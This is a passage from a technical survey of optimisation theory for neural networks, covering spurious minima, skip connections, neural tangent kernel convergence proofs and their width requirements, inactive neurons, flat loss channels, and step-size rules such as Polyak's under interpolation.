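Zimmermann and colleagues extend the minimum to wider students by splitting the neuron at 65.4° into as many copies as needed, all in the same direction and each with a positive share of its length. The result is still a local minimum. If the copies move slightly apart, merging them into one neuron with their total length and average angle does not raise the risk, because the relevant curvature at 65.4° is positive. The merged student is close to the original three-neuron minimum, so its risk is at least as high as the risk there. Therefore,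 no small change to the wider student can lower the risk.

This is compatible with the splitting theorem of Safran and colleagues, which requires perpendicular teacher neurons and guarantees only that splitting at least one neuron gives a saddle. Zimmermann and colleagues can choose to split a neuron that does not give one.

In a wide student of this kind, some neurons must point in the same direction wherever training settles. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, for two-dimensional inputs and positive output weights, the neurons at any critical point have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. A student with 1,000 neurons and a three-neuron teacher can settle only where its neurons point in at most six distinct directions.

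### Adding a linear skip connection

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the network's output, where b is a trainable vector, so the input also reaches the output without passing through the hidden layer. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that it removes the spurious minima under these conditions:

- the inputs are Gaussian, and the student and teacher are both ReLU networks without biases but with a skip connection (the teacher's may be zero);
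- the teacher's output weights are positive, and the directions of its neurons lie in a single plane, though the inputs may have any number of coordinates;
- the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.

Every local minimum where the student's output weights are nonnegative then has zero risk. The theorem does not cover local minima with negative output weights.

The proof starts from the identity behind the exact fit in the three-point example,

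ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

If we apply it to every neuron, the network becomes a sum of absolute values plus a linear function of x. Replacing x by −x leaves the absolute values unchanged and reverses the sign of the linear function. Since x and −x are equally likely, the two parts are uncorrelated, and the risk is the sum of one term for the absolute values and another for the linear functions. For a student without a skip connection, with all output weights equal to 1, the second term is

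⅛ ‖Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ‖².

Without a skip connection, the same weights have to make both the linear term and the absolute values small. A skip connection can bring the linear term to zero whatever the neurons' weights are, which leaves only the absolute values.

The absolute value of w·x is the same for w and −w, so reversing a neuron affects only the linear part. In the three-neuron example, a student that reverses every teacher neuron differs from the teacher by exactly (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)·x. A skip connection with b = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ would supply this difference and make the fit exact. Without one, training can only reduce the difference by changing the directions and lengths of the student's neurons, and it gets stuck at the setting in the table.

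Something similar happens with six perpendicular neurons. The linear part needs 1, but the reversed neuron contributes −0.60 and the other five contribute 0.31 each, for a total of 0.94. The skip theorem does not apply to this teacher, because six perpendicular directions do not fit in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but they have no replacement for the part of their proof that uses it.

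That part of the proof treats each neuron as a line through the origin, since its two opposite directions are now equivalent. At a spurious minimum, the student's lines would all have to be distinct and alternate with the teacher's around the circle. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the widths are equal, the proof constructs a small change to the weights that lowers the risk. The inequality used in this last step came from an AI-assisted proof search, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

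Earlier guarantees for networks with skip connections were weaker. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that several of them compare the local minima only with the best linear predictor, which can fit a nonlinear teacher poorly.

### From unlimited data to a finite sample

The empirical risk on a finite data set can have small dips that the population risk lacks. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore consider only minima that are lowest within a fixed distance r. They prove that for every r, if the inputs represent the Gaussian distribution accurately enough for that r and the teacher labels them without noise, every such minimum with nonnegative output weights has zero empirical risk. The other conditions of the skip theorem still apply.

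The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some of these minima had positive risk on a sequence of ever more accurate data sets. A subsequence of the minima would converge to a local minimum of the population risk, where the student matches the teacher on every input and so has zero risk on every data set. But the minima in the subsequence would eventually lie within distance r of this limit, so they would not be the lowest points in their neighbourhoods.

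For independent Gaussian inputs, the result holds with high probability given enough examples, but this form of argument does not specify how many, and the number may grow as r shrinks. The theorem also leaves open whether minima with smaller neighbourhoods can trap training.

### Rarely reached minima can still exist

Huang and colleagues count how often training reaches spurious minima, while Zimmermann and colleagues prove whether such minima exist. A success rate of 99.63% with two extra neurons is therefore compatible with spurious minima existing at every width. The teachers also differ. In the three-neuron example, the teacher's directions lie in a plane and so cannot all be perpendicular to one another, which means the runs with 17 perpendicular neurons do not test that example. The existence proof does not show how often gradient descent would end at the example's spurious minima.

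A lack of stuck runs also doesn't prove that there are no spurious minima. If none of 1,000 random starts gets stuck, the true rate of getting stuck could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a type of critical point that is provably a local minimum for essentially every input dimension. All minima of this type are spurious, but standard gradient methods with the usual random starts never found them. The same methods do find another type of spurious minimum, which has a lower risk.

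## Does gradient descent reach the zero-risk minima?

If a shallow network is wide enough, gradient descent from random starting weights brings its squared training error to zero with probability close to one. The proofs require far more neurons than are needed in practice. Most of the theorems do not apply to networks with only a few parameters per example, where training sometimes gets close to zero risk and sometimes stops well above it.

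### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prompted much of this theory with experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label from its ten classes, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They then trained standard image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, using the same settings as for the true labels.

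| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random noise, and began to converge sooner on them than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images are easier to tell apart. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

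The paper describes the shallow network as converging to zero loss, but at 99.34% accuracy the network misclassifies about 330 images. Under cross-entropy, each of these contributes at least ln 2, so the average loss is at least 0.0046.

Weight decay made random labels harder to fit. With it, AlexNet failed to converge, and the ImageNet network's training accuracy fell from 95.20% to 87.81%. Optimisation did not necessarily fail, because the training risk can be positive at the minimum of the penalised objective.

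Without weight decay, both the expressive error and the optimisation error must have been small, even though the labels followed no pattern. An explanation of why training is easy therefore cannot depend on such a pattern. Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) started from this observation in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* and sought a proof for arbitrary labels.

### Why the errors shrink

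The proof follows the network's errors instead of its weights. Let r be the vector of the n errors, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let J be the Jacobian of the network's outputs, with one row for each example and one column for each of the p parameters. Half the summed squared error, L = ½‖r‖², has gradient Jᵀr. This gradient is zero at a critical point, and if J has rank n there, r must also be zero, so the point has zero risk.

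Under gradient flow, the errors satisfy

dr/dt = −Kr, where K = JJᵀ.

The n-by-n matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j measures how much a small step that raises the output on one also raises the output on the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays at or above some λ > 0, then

d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀKr ≤ −2λ‖r‖²,

so ‖r(t)‖² is at most exp(−2λt)‖r(0)‖². Gradient descent with a small enough step size η behaves similarly. Du and colleagues write each step as multiplication of the errors by I − ηK, up to a correction, which shrinks them by at least a constant factor.

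J usually has rank n at random initialisation, even at modest widths. But J changes during training, so the proof must show that λ stays above zero. Extra width helps because each neuron then has to change less.

A linear network shows this exactly. Suppose it has one training example, with input 1 and label 1, and outputs (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ. Half the neurons start with v = w = 1 and the other half with v = 1 and w = −1, so the output starts at zero. The kernel is the average of vⱼ² + wⱼ², which starts at 2. Under gradient flow, it grows to 2√(1 + 1/m) by the time the output reaches the label.

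| Width | Largest change in any weight | Kernel at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.272 | 2.236 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 2.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.0001 |

Training is called lazy when the weights barely move and the kernel is nearly constant. In very wide nonlinear networks, the kernel stays close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs, the activation and the distribution of the initial weights.

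For nonlinear networks, the proof uses contradiction to avoid circular reasoning. The kernel stays well conditioned because the weights move little, and the weights move little because the errors shrink quickly, which in turn requires a well-conditioned kernel. If some neuron eventually moved further than the proof allows, there would be a first moment when this happened. Until that moment, the errors would have shrunk at the required rate, so the neuron's total movement would be less than the allowed distance, which is a contradiction.

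Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved the whole argument in the proof checker Lean for shallow networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. As in the existence proof at width 2n/d, the neurons start in pairs that cancel, and the biases stay fixed. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel at the start, and the network is wide enough, then with high probability

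‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2).

The required width follows from how far the neurons move. Each neuron moves by at most a constant times √n‖y‖/(λ₀√m). The entries of the kernel change in proportion to this distance, so the n-by-n kernel matrix changes by at most about n times as much. For the total change to stay below a fraction of λ₀, the width m must be at least of order n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴, or n⁴/λ₀⁴ if the labels are of order 1.

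Because of its constants, the theorem requires far more neurons than n⁴. For 16 training examples with 8 coordinates each, n⁴ is 65,536, but Zhu calculates that the theorem needs at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Much of the difference comes from dividing by λ₀⁴, since λ₀ is only about 0.05 in this case. Sixteen neurons are enough to fit any labels on these inputs.

### The shape of the zero-risk set

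Fitting n labels exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns. Near any solution where the Jacobian J has rank n, the implicit function theorem shows that the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. The risk (1 − vw)², for example, has two parameters and one training example, and its solutions form the curve vw = 1. The shallow CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs for each of 50,000 training images, which gives 500,000 equations. If it fitted fixed target outputs exactly and J had full rank there, the zero-risk set near that solution would have 709,866 dimensions.

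The surface of zero-risk settings is usually curved, and when it is, the risk is not convex even close to a global minimum. If the risk were convex in some neighbourhood, the midpoint of any two zero-risk settings there would also have zero risk. On the curve vw = 1, the midpoint of (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) has a risk of about 0.00008. Choosing two closer points on the curve makes the risk at the midpoint smaller, but never zero.

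Convergence proofs replace convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL.

For squared error, the condition on the kernel gives ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr ≥ λ‖r‖². Where this inequality holds, the gradient is large whenever the loss is large, so no critical point can have positive loss. The inequality does not constrain the curvature of the zero-risk set.

It also limits how far the weights travel. Integrating the length of the gradient along the path gives a total distance of at most ‖r(0)‖/√λ. Gradient flow therefore reaches zero risk whenever the inequality holds throughout a ball of this radius around the starting weights. In the linear example, ‖r(0)‖ = 1 and λ = 2, so the distance is at most 0.707. At a width of 10,000, the weights end almost exactly that far from their starting point, although no single weight changes by more than about 0.005.

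The Polyak-Lojasiewicz inequality cannot hold over the whole parameter space if there is a saddle point or a spurious minimum with positive risk, because the gradient is zero there. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves a local version for shallow linear networks, with constants that depend on the current weights. It then derives a geometric convergence rate without requiring infinite width or infinitesimal step size.

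*From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) also works with local regions, for nonlinear networks of finite width. It builds on a width condition that grows with the cube of the depth and does not include n. But the kernel JJᵀ has rank at most p, so a positive λ still requires at least as many parameters as examples. Chen and Moore show that adding layers can reduce the Jacobian's rank and so make gradient descent less efficient.

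### How wide the network has to be

Successive proofs have reduced the required width. An early proof by Du and co-authors required about n⁶ neurons for shallow ReLU networks, and a later paper by Du and colleagues reduced this to n⁴ by using smooth activations. The later paper compares its result with that of Allen-Zhu and co-authors, who covered deep ReLU networks at a width of order n³⁰.

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) lowered the requirement for shallow networks with smooth activations to about n² parameters, or n²/d neurons. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowered it further, to about n^(3/2)/d neurons.

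Two theorems from 2026 require more neurons than this but are better in other ways. Zhu's proof is computer-checked. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the weights stay close to their starting values.

The last column of the table gives the widths for 1,000 examples with 20 coordinates each. All the widths omit constants, logarithms and factors such as powers of 1/λ₀, so they are useful for comparing rates of growth but not for choosing a width.

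| Result | Network | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and co-authors | deep, ReLU | n³⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| Du and co-authors, earlier paper | shallow, ReLU | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Du and colleagues | smooth, fixed depth | n⁴ | 10¹² |
| Zhu | shallow, smooth and bounded | n⁴ | 10¹² |
| Tsipory and colleagues | smooth and bounded, fixed depth, noisy training | n² | 1,000,000 |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | shallow, smooth | n²/d | 50,000 |
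| *Subquadratic Overparameterization* | shallow, smooth | n^(3/2)/d | 1,600 |
| Floor from counting parameters | shallow | n/d | 50 |

Tsipory and colleagues add random noise and a weak weight decay to gradient flow. Noise pushes the weights away from where they started, so the usual argument fails. Tsipory and colleagues instead use the long-run distribution of this kind of training, which is closely related to the distribution of the starting weights. Any event extremely unlikely at the start therefore remains unlikely throughout training.

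If q is the probability that the kernel is badly conditioned at the start, and β measures how weak the noise is, then the probability of bad conditioning at any later time is at most about q^(1/β), ignoring constants. With β = 1,000, getting this bound down to 1% requires q to be about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Such tiny values are possible because q falls exponentially as the width grows relative to n. Since β must be at least of order n, the width has to be of order n². With constant noise, the theorem only guarantees that the expected loss falls to a positive floor. For shallow networks, the loss provably converges to zero if the noise is eventually removed.

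Some results have weaker requirements because they concern a different problem. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) proves convergence for deep networks whose number of parameters grows only in proportion to n, up to a logarithmic factor. This does not imply that n/d neurons are enough for a shallow network, because a deep network can have n neurons in its last hidden layer and still have only about n parameters if the earlier layers are narrow.

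*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Ji and Telgarsky with showing that, for logistic loss, a width that grows only as a power of log n can be enough. When the input dimension is fixed, a network this narrow cannot produce every labelling of a large data set, so any such result must assume something about the labels.

In practice, networks seem to need far fewer parameters than the proofs for squared error require. *Towards moderate overparameterization* observes that many networks interpolate once they have a constant factor more parameters than training examples.

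### Training narrow networks

Zero risk is possible at a width of 2n/d for certain smooth activations, but ordinary training does not always reach it. Zhang and colleagues, who proved that existence theorem, tested shallow tanh networks on 1,000 random inputs with 200 coordinates each, so 2n/d was 10. They used widths from 20 to 1,200, trained each network for two million steps, and chose the best of seven step sizes.

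Plain gradient descent did well on wide networks but ended with a large loss on narrow ones, where the smallest singular value of the Jacobian was also close to zero. The convergence proofs use width to prevent this failure, in which the weights move so far that the Jacobian loses rank or nearly does. The gradient can then vanish while the errors are still large.

The task was harder than an ordinary regression problem because the network could not learn the rule and had to memorise the labels. Each label was the square of the sum of the input's coordinates, which stays the same when the input changes sign, but the output of a tanh network without biases changes sign with its input.

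The alternative method of Zhang and colleagues differs from plain training in three ways:

- The neurons start in pairs that cancel.
- The output weights in each pair remain opposite throughout training.
- After each step, the method moves the hidden weights back to within a distance ε of their starting values if they have gone further.

They prove that any point satisfying the usual optimality conditions for this constrained problem has a loss of order ε², but they do not prove that training reaches such a point. In the experiments, the method reached a low loss at every width tested.

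The experiment suggests that the paired structure matters more to this success than the constraint, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. The method also worked with ε = 1,000, which is so large that the constraint had no effect. Adding the constraint to an ordinary network, without the pairs, failed when both ε and the width were small. The theory, however, requires both the pairs and the constraint.

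Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CIFAR-10 with random labels, for 1,000 passes through the data.

| Hidden neurons | ReLU, training accuracy | Tanh, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 99.31% | 98.72% |
| 2,048 | 99.84% | 99.27% |

In the experiment of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, plain stochastic gradient descent reached 99.34% training accuracy with 512 neurons. The two studies differ in many details, but this result shows that plain training does not fail on every network with far fewer neurons than examples. The 512-neuron network had about 2.4 parameters for each of its 500,000 outputs, fewer than the roughly four per label in the narrowest tanh network. However, a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, whereas reaching zero squared error requires matching every label exactly.

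### Inactive neurons

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that training can fail to reach the global minimum. For ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights and biases, trained with squared error on distinct inputs, the probability that the risk stays strictly above its infimum throughout training tends to one as the networks grow wider or deeper. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam (a widely used variant that adapts the step size for each parameter) and several other methods.

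The cause is neurons that are inactive on every input from the start. Their gradients are zero, so training never changes them. A large network almost certainly has some of these neurons, and using them could lower its risk.

For a shallow network, a short calculation shows what they cost. Three ReLU neurons can form a narrow spike,

ReLU(t + τ) − 2ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − τ),

where t = u·x − u·xᵢ. For a suitable direction u and a small enough τ, the spike is positive at xᵢ and zero at every other training input. Three inactive neurons could therefore correct the error on any one example without affecting the others. The largest squared error is at least as big as the average, R, so correcting it would lower the risk by at least R/n. The infimum is therefore at most (1 − 1/n)R, and R exceeds it by a factor of at least n/(n − 1). With 3k inactive neurons, the factor is n/(n − k).

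Suppose a network of 100 neurons is trained on 1,000 randomly labelled inputs between −1 and 1, with its initial hidden weights and biases all drawn from the same Gaussian. Each neuron has a ¼ chance of being inactive across the interval, so about 25 neurons never change during training. With different parameters, those neurons could have formed eight spikes, so the final risk is at least 0.8% above the infimum. The calculation gives no upper limit on the gap. Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed in practice by reaching a risk close to the infimum.

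The effect depends strongly on the inputs and the starting weights. In 20 dimensions, the chance that such a neuron is inactive on the entire cube from −1 to 1 is less than two in a trillion, though it may be inactive on a finite data set more often. If the biases start at zero, a neuron with nonzero hidden weights is always active somewhere in the cube, because w·x and w·(−x) have opposite signs.

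Very deep networks can also fail because a layer starts with only negative weights and biases. Such a layer outputs zero whenever its inputs come from earlier ReLU neurons, so the network gives the same output for every example. If the layers have a bounded width, each has some fixed chance of starting this way, so a network with enough layers almost certainly contains one that does.

None of this contradicts the convergence proofs, because Do and colleagues assume that the infimum of the risk is positive. For a shallow network with distinct inputs, this requires fewer neurons than examples, so the data set has to grow with the network. The convergence theorems apply to networks that can fit every label. Those networks may also have inactive neurons, but the remaining ones are enough to bring the risk to zero. If the infimum is zero, the lower bound on R in the calculation above is also zero.

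The non-convergence theorem does not apply to a narrow network that can only just fit its data, because the infimum of the risk is zero. Such a network is also usually too small for the convergence theorems. Inactive neurons reduce the number that can learn, and may leave too few to fit the labels.

### Bad starting points

Unlucky or deliberately chosen starting weights can make training fail in wide networks too. For example, gradient descent never moves if it starts at the spurious minimum of the sigmoid network on three points. The columns of the Jacobian there are all multiples of (1, 1, 1) or (−1, 0, 1), so the Jacobian has rank 2 at every width.

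This is compatible with the convergence theorems because they assume random starting weights, and such a start then has probability zero. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* found poor minima through a search guided by theory, so those minima do not contradict the theorems either.

### Weights that grow without bound

Training sometimes does not approach a minimum at finite weights. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels along which the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly (*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*). Along these channels, two neurons' hidden weights become nearly equal, while one neuron's output weight grows towards plus infinity and the other's towards minus infinity.

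Together, the two neurons approximate a derivative, like the pairs in the memorisation constructions and in several of the cases where the risk has no minimiser. If their hidden weights are w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length one, and their output weights grow in proportion to 1/ε, their combined output approaches

c σ(w·x) + a(Δ·x) σ′(w·x)

as ε shrinks to zero. The second term is a linear function multiplied by a gate.

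Along a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε². Each doubling of the output weights therefore cuts the excess to a quarter and the slope along the channel to an eighth. The channel looks flat, so a training run inside it is easy to mistake for one that has reached an ordinary minimum.

In other directions, the channel's curvature grows in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it cannot reduce ε below a level proportional to √η. A step size 100 times smaller lets the output weights grow ten times larger and reduces the excess loss by a factor of about 100. In a small example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam both entered a channel easily and then stalled near its beginning.

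Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random starting weights. On every data set, a substantial share of the runs ended in channels, and this was more common when the target function was rougher. Final losses in channels were similar to those at minima with finite weights. In one example with two neurons, the lowest possible loss was approached by following a channel to infinity.

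They also found that in networks of up to five neurons without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on a plateau that arises from copying a neuron, where two neurons have identical hidden weights. Adding biases removed almost all of these cases, but the weights kept growing in many runs.

When the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds throughout training, it limits how far the parameters can travel, which rules out channels. The networks in these experiments were far too small for the convergence proofs that rely on it to apply. The largest shallow ones had 289 parameters for 10,000 training examples, so they could not fit arbitrary labels. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels to occur in large models as well, but have not yet measured how often training enters them.

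## What does knowing the minimum risk explain about training?

If the lowest possible training loss is zero, any loss left at the end of training is optimisation error. A minimum of zero also lets stochastic gradient descent converge without decreasing its step size, at least when the losses are convex. Knowing the minimum does not explain why training reaches it, or whether the trained network will predict well on new data. This reasoning mostly does not apply to large language models, because their training loss stays far above zero.

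### Reading the final loss

Suppose someone trains 200 ReLU neurons on 1,000 randomly labelled examples with 20 coordinates each, in general position, and the loss ends at 0.15. The construction of Bubeck and colleagues fits these labels exactly with 200 neurons, so the minimum is zero and all of the 0.15 is optimisation error. A different initialisation or longer training might remove it, and extra neurons are not necessary.

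With 40 neurons, the cause of the same final loss of 0.15 is unclear. The network has 880 parameters, too few to fit most lists of 1,000 real-valued labels, so the infimum of its loss is almost certainly above zero, but the exact value is unknown. If a second run reaches 0.09, the first run's optimisation error was at least 0.06. The remaining 0.09 could come from the network's limited capacity, from training that didn't reach the infimum, or from both.

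Knowing the minimum risk is just as useful when it is above zero. On the three-point data set, two ReLU neurons can reach zero loss, so training that ends at 0.1689 has failed. For one sigmoid neuron with an output constant, the infimum is ⅙, so the same loss is within 0.003 of the best possible.

If a loss cannot be negative, no analysis is needed to show that a run ending near zero has nearly minimised it. Zero loss implies a global minimum, as Hardt and Recht note in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), and a run that ends at 0.001 has an optimisation error of at most 0.001, whatever the minimum is.

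*Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers* (2025) uses an upper bound on the global minimum to test training with weight decay. The data came from a small transformer with known parameters, so an exact fit existed. At those parameters, the objective consists only of the weight decay penalty, so the global minimum can be no higher than that penalty. In a run of 50,000 training steps, the objective fell below this bound only after about 10,000. Before then, the run could not have reached a global minimum. Afterwards, it might have been approaching one, or a local minimum that also satisfies the bound.

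### Gradient noise and constant step sizes

Under squared error, the gradient of the loss on example i is 2(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), which is zero if the network fits that example. At a zero-risk solution every example's gradient is zero, so stochastic gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged whichever examples it draws. At a minimum with positive risk, the gradients cancel only on average, so individual steps keep moving the weights away from the minimum.

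The simplest case is a model that outputs a single number z for every input. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves z a fifth of the way towards the label of the example drawn. If all the labels are 1 and z starts at 0, the squared error after 50 steps is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If half the labels are 0 and half are 1, the best output is ½, but z keeps fluctuating around it, so the risk stays about 0.028 above its minimum on average. Halving the step size lowers this excess to about 0.013, but removing it entirely requires a step size that shrinks to zero.

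*Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) gives the general version for strongly convex objectives, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With a constant step size, the iterates converge geometrically if the noise at the solution is zero, and otherwise converge only to within a noise floor. Least squares with more parameters than examples is not strongly convex, because the parameters can move in some directions without changing the fit. The analysis must instead use the distance to the set of solutions, or a condition such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

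Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, drop the requirement of strong convexity. They assume that each example's loss is convex and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most β. For any constant step size η below 2/β, the expected excess risk after T steps is at most

1056 [D²/(η(2 − βη)³T) + ησ²/(2 − βη)⁴] (1 + ln T)³,

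where D is the distance from the start to a minimiser and σ² is the mean squared length of the individual gradients there. With zero risk σ² = 0, and only the term that shrinks with T remains.

The bound applies to the final weights, which practitioners usually keep, whereas classical results apply to an average of the weights over the run. At η = 1/β, the best earlier guarantee for the final weights shrank only like 1/√T. The proof compares the run with a copy that skips a block of consecutive updates. Since the examples are independent draws, the copy behaves statistically like the original run at an earlier time. After the skipped block, both runs take steps on the same examples, and when the losses are convex, these steps never move their weights further apart. The typical gradient therefore cannot change much between the two times.

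The constants in the bound are large. If η = 1/β and βD² = 1, the excess risk is at most 0.5 at the start, but the bound is 3.4 after a million steps and about 0.01 after a billion. The theorem establishes the rate but is little use for predicting how long a particular run will take.

*Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (2026) covers constant steps in the same range and a line search that chooses each step by testing it on the sampled example. It also assumes convex losses. In a neural network, the individual gradients still vanish at zero risk, but these theorems do not show that training reaches zero risk. They also require a minimiser to exist, which excludes cross-entropy with hard labels on separable data. With weight decay, gradient noise returns at the minimum, because minimising the loss plus the penalty usually leaves small errors on individual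 examples.

### Step sizes that use the minimum value

Polyak's step-size rule needs the minimum value of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the current point of a convex loss L with minimum L*. A step of size η changes the squared distance to a minimiser by at most

−2η(L − L*) + η²‖g‖².

This is lowest at η = (L − L*)/‖g‖². If the minimum is zero, the rule needs only the current loss and gradient.

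For L = (z − 1)², the rule halves the distance to 1 at every step. Setting L* = 0 when the true minimum is higher can make the step far too large. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally common, the full risk is (z − ½)² + ¼, so L* = ¼. From a distance of 0.1 from the best output, the rule with L* = ¼ moves z to a distance of 0.05. With L* = 0, it overshoots and lands 1.2 away on the other side.

The stochastic version applies the rule to one example at a time. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) proves that it keeps the convergence rates of the full-gradient version if all the examples share a minimiser and that minimiser is unique. Over-parameterised networks usually satisfy the first condition but not the second, since their zero-risk solutions form surfaces. *Stochastic Heavy Ball with Polyak Step Size and Armijo Line Search* (2026) adds momentum, which carries part of each step into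 the next. For convex losses with a shared minimiser, the paper bounds the expected sum of the excess risks over the whole run. Since the excess risks are nonnegative and their expected sum is finite, the risk converges to its minimum with probability one.

When the examples conflict, zero is no longer the right minimum to use for each one. In the case with labels 0 and 1, each example's own loss can reach zero, but both losses are ¼ at the best shared output, ½. A rule that uses zero moves z halfway to a random label at every step, so z never settles. If the rule instead uses ¼ and skips the step when the sampled loss is lower, its steps shrink to zero as z approaches ½.

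*Analysis of an Idealized Stochastic Polyak Method* (2025) proves a convergence rate of 1/√T for a step-size rule that uses the losses at the shared solution, and the rate improves if the model can interpolate. These losses are rarely available. *Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (2025) replaces them with lower bounds, but guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The neighbourhood disappears when the bounds are exact, as they are for squared error when the minimum risk is zero.

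### Is training easy because all local minima are global?

The idea that training works because all local minima are global has some support. Nguyen and Hein begin by observing that practitioners train large networks without apparently getting stuck in poor solutions. They also cite a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which local minima have a loss close to the global minimum and quickly become rarer as the loss increases. Safran and Shamir mention other non-convex problems, such as matrix completion and phase retrieval, that provably have no spurious minima under suitable assumptions. Linear networks are another example.

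The claim is false as a general statement about nonlinear networks, because spurious minima exist in ReLU networks on almost any data and in sigmoid networks of every width on some data. Training can still succeed if the starting weights rarely lead to these minima, as in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, or if the spurious minima that training reaches have low risk.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe another explanation, based on distance. In an over-parameterised network, the set of zero-risk solutions may pass close to most starting points, so that gradient descent reaches it before meeting an obstacle. Convergence proofs confirm this for very wide networks, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari call the general explanation essentially conjectural.

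A landscape without bad local minima does not guarantee fast training either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Zach Furman and co-authors, September 2026) shows this with tree tensor networks, which arrange their maps in a tree rather than in a chain as deep linear networks do. Each map can take several vectors as input and is linear in each one separately, just as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, such maps can compute AND, OR and other logical operations, so the whole tree can compute any logical formula that uses each variable at most once.

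The main theorem is that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum of minimum norm has zero population risk under squared error. A parameter setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared parameters. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm setting passes only through minimum-norm settings, and weight decay leads towards them. Without the norm condition, spurious minima can exist, but there is still a path from every non-optimal setting to a lower risk along which the risk never rises. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem.

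These networks can represent parity functions, which report whether an odd number of bits in some chosen subset are 1. In the standard model, where gradient descent sees only averages over the data with limited precision, it cannot learn the class of all parities in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so these averages give very little information about which parity is the target, and with 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ candidates.

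For the parity of all k bits, Furman and co-authors examine the setting where every entry of every map is ½. The network then gives "odd" and "even" a score of ½ each, whatever the input. This is a saddle point, so a path downwards exists, but it is almost flat at first. Within a small distance r of the saddle, the risk can fall by at most a constant times r^(k/2 + 1). For 32 bits, making r ten times smaller makes this bound 10¹⁷ times smaller, compared with 100 times smaller at an ordinary saddle.

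The hardness theorem and the saddle calculation do not prove that this saddle makes parities hard to learn, because the theorem concerns an unknown subset of bits and the calculation concerns one known parity. But there are no spurious minima of minimum norm, so they cannot be the cause.

### Hard for small networks, easy for wide ones

Zero risk can also be possible but hard to find in ReLU networks. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding the best fit for a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even getting within a large factor of the lowest squared error is NP-hard.

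If a single neuron can fit the data exactly, linear programming can find its weights efficiently. They must satisfy w·xᵢ = yᵢ wherever the label is positive and w·xᵢ ≤ 0 wherever it is zero. With two or more neurons, an algorithm would also have to work out which neurons are active on which examples, and finding the weights is NP-hard even if an exact fit exists. So a guarantee that the minimum is zero does not, in general, make it possible to find the minimum efficiently.

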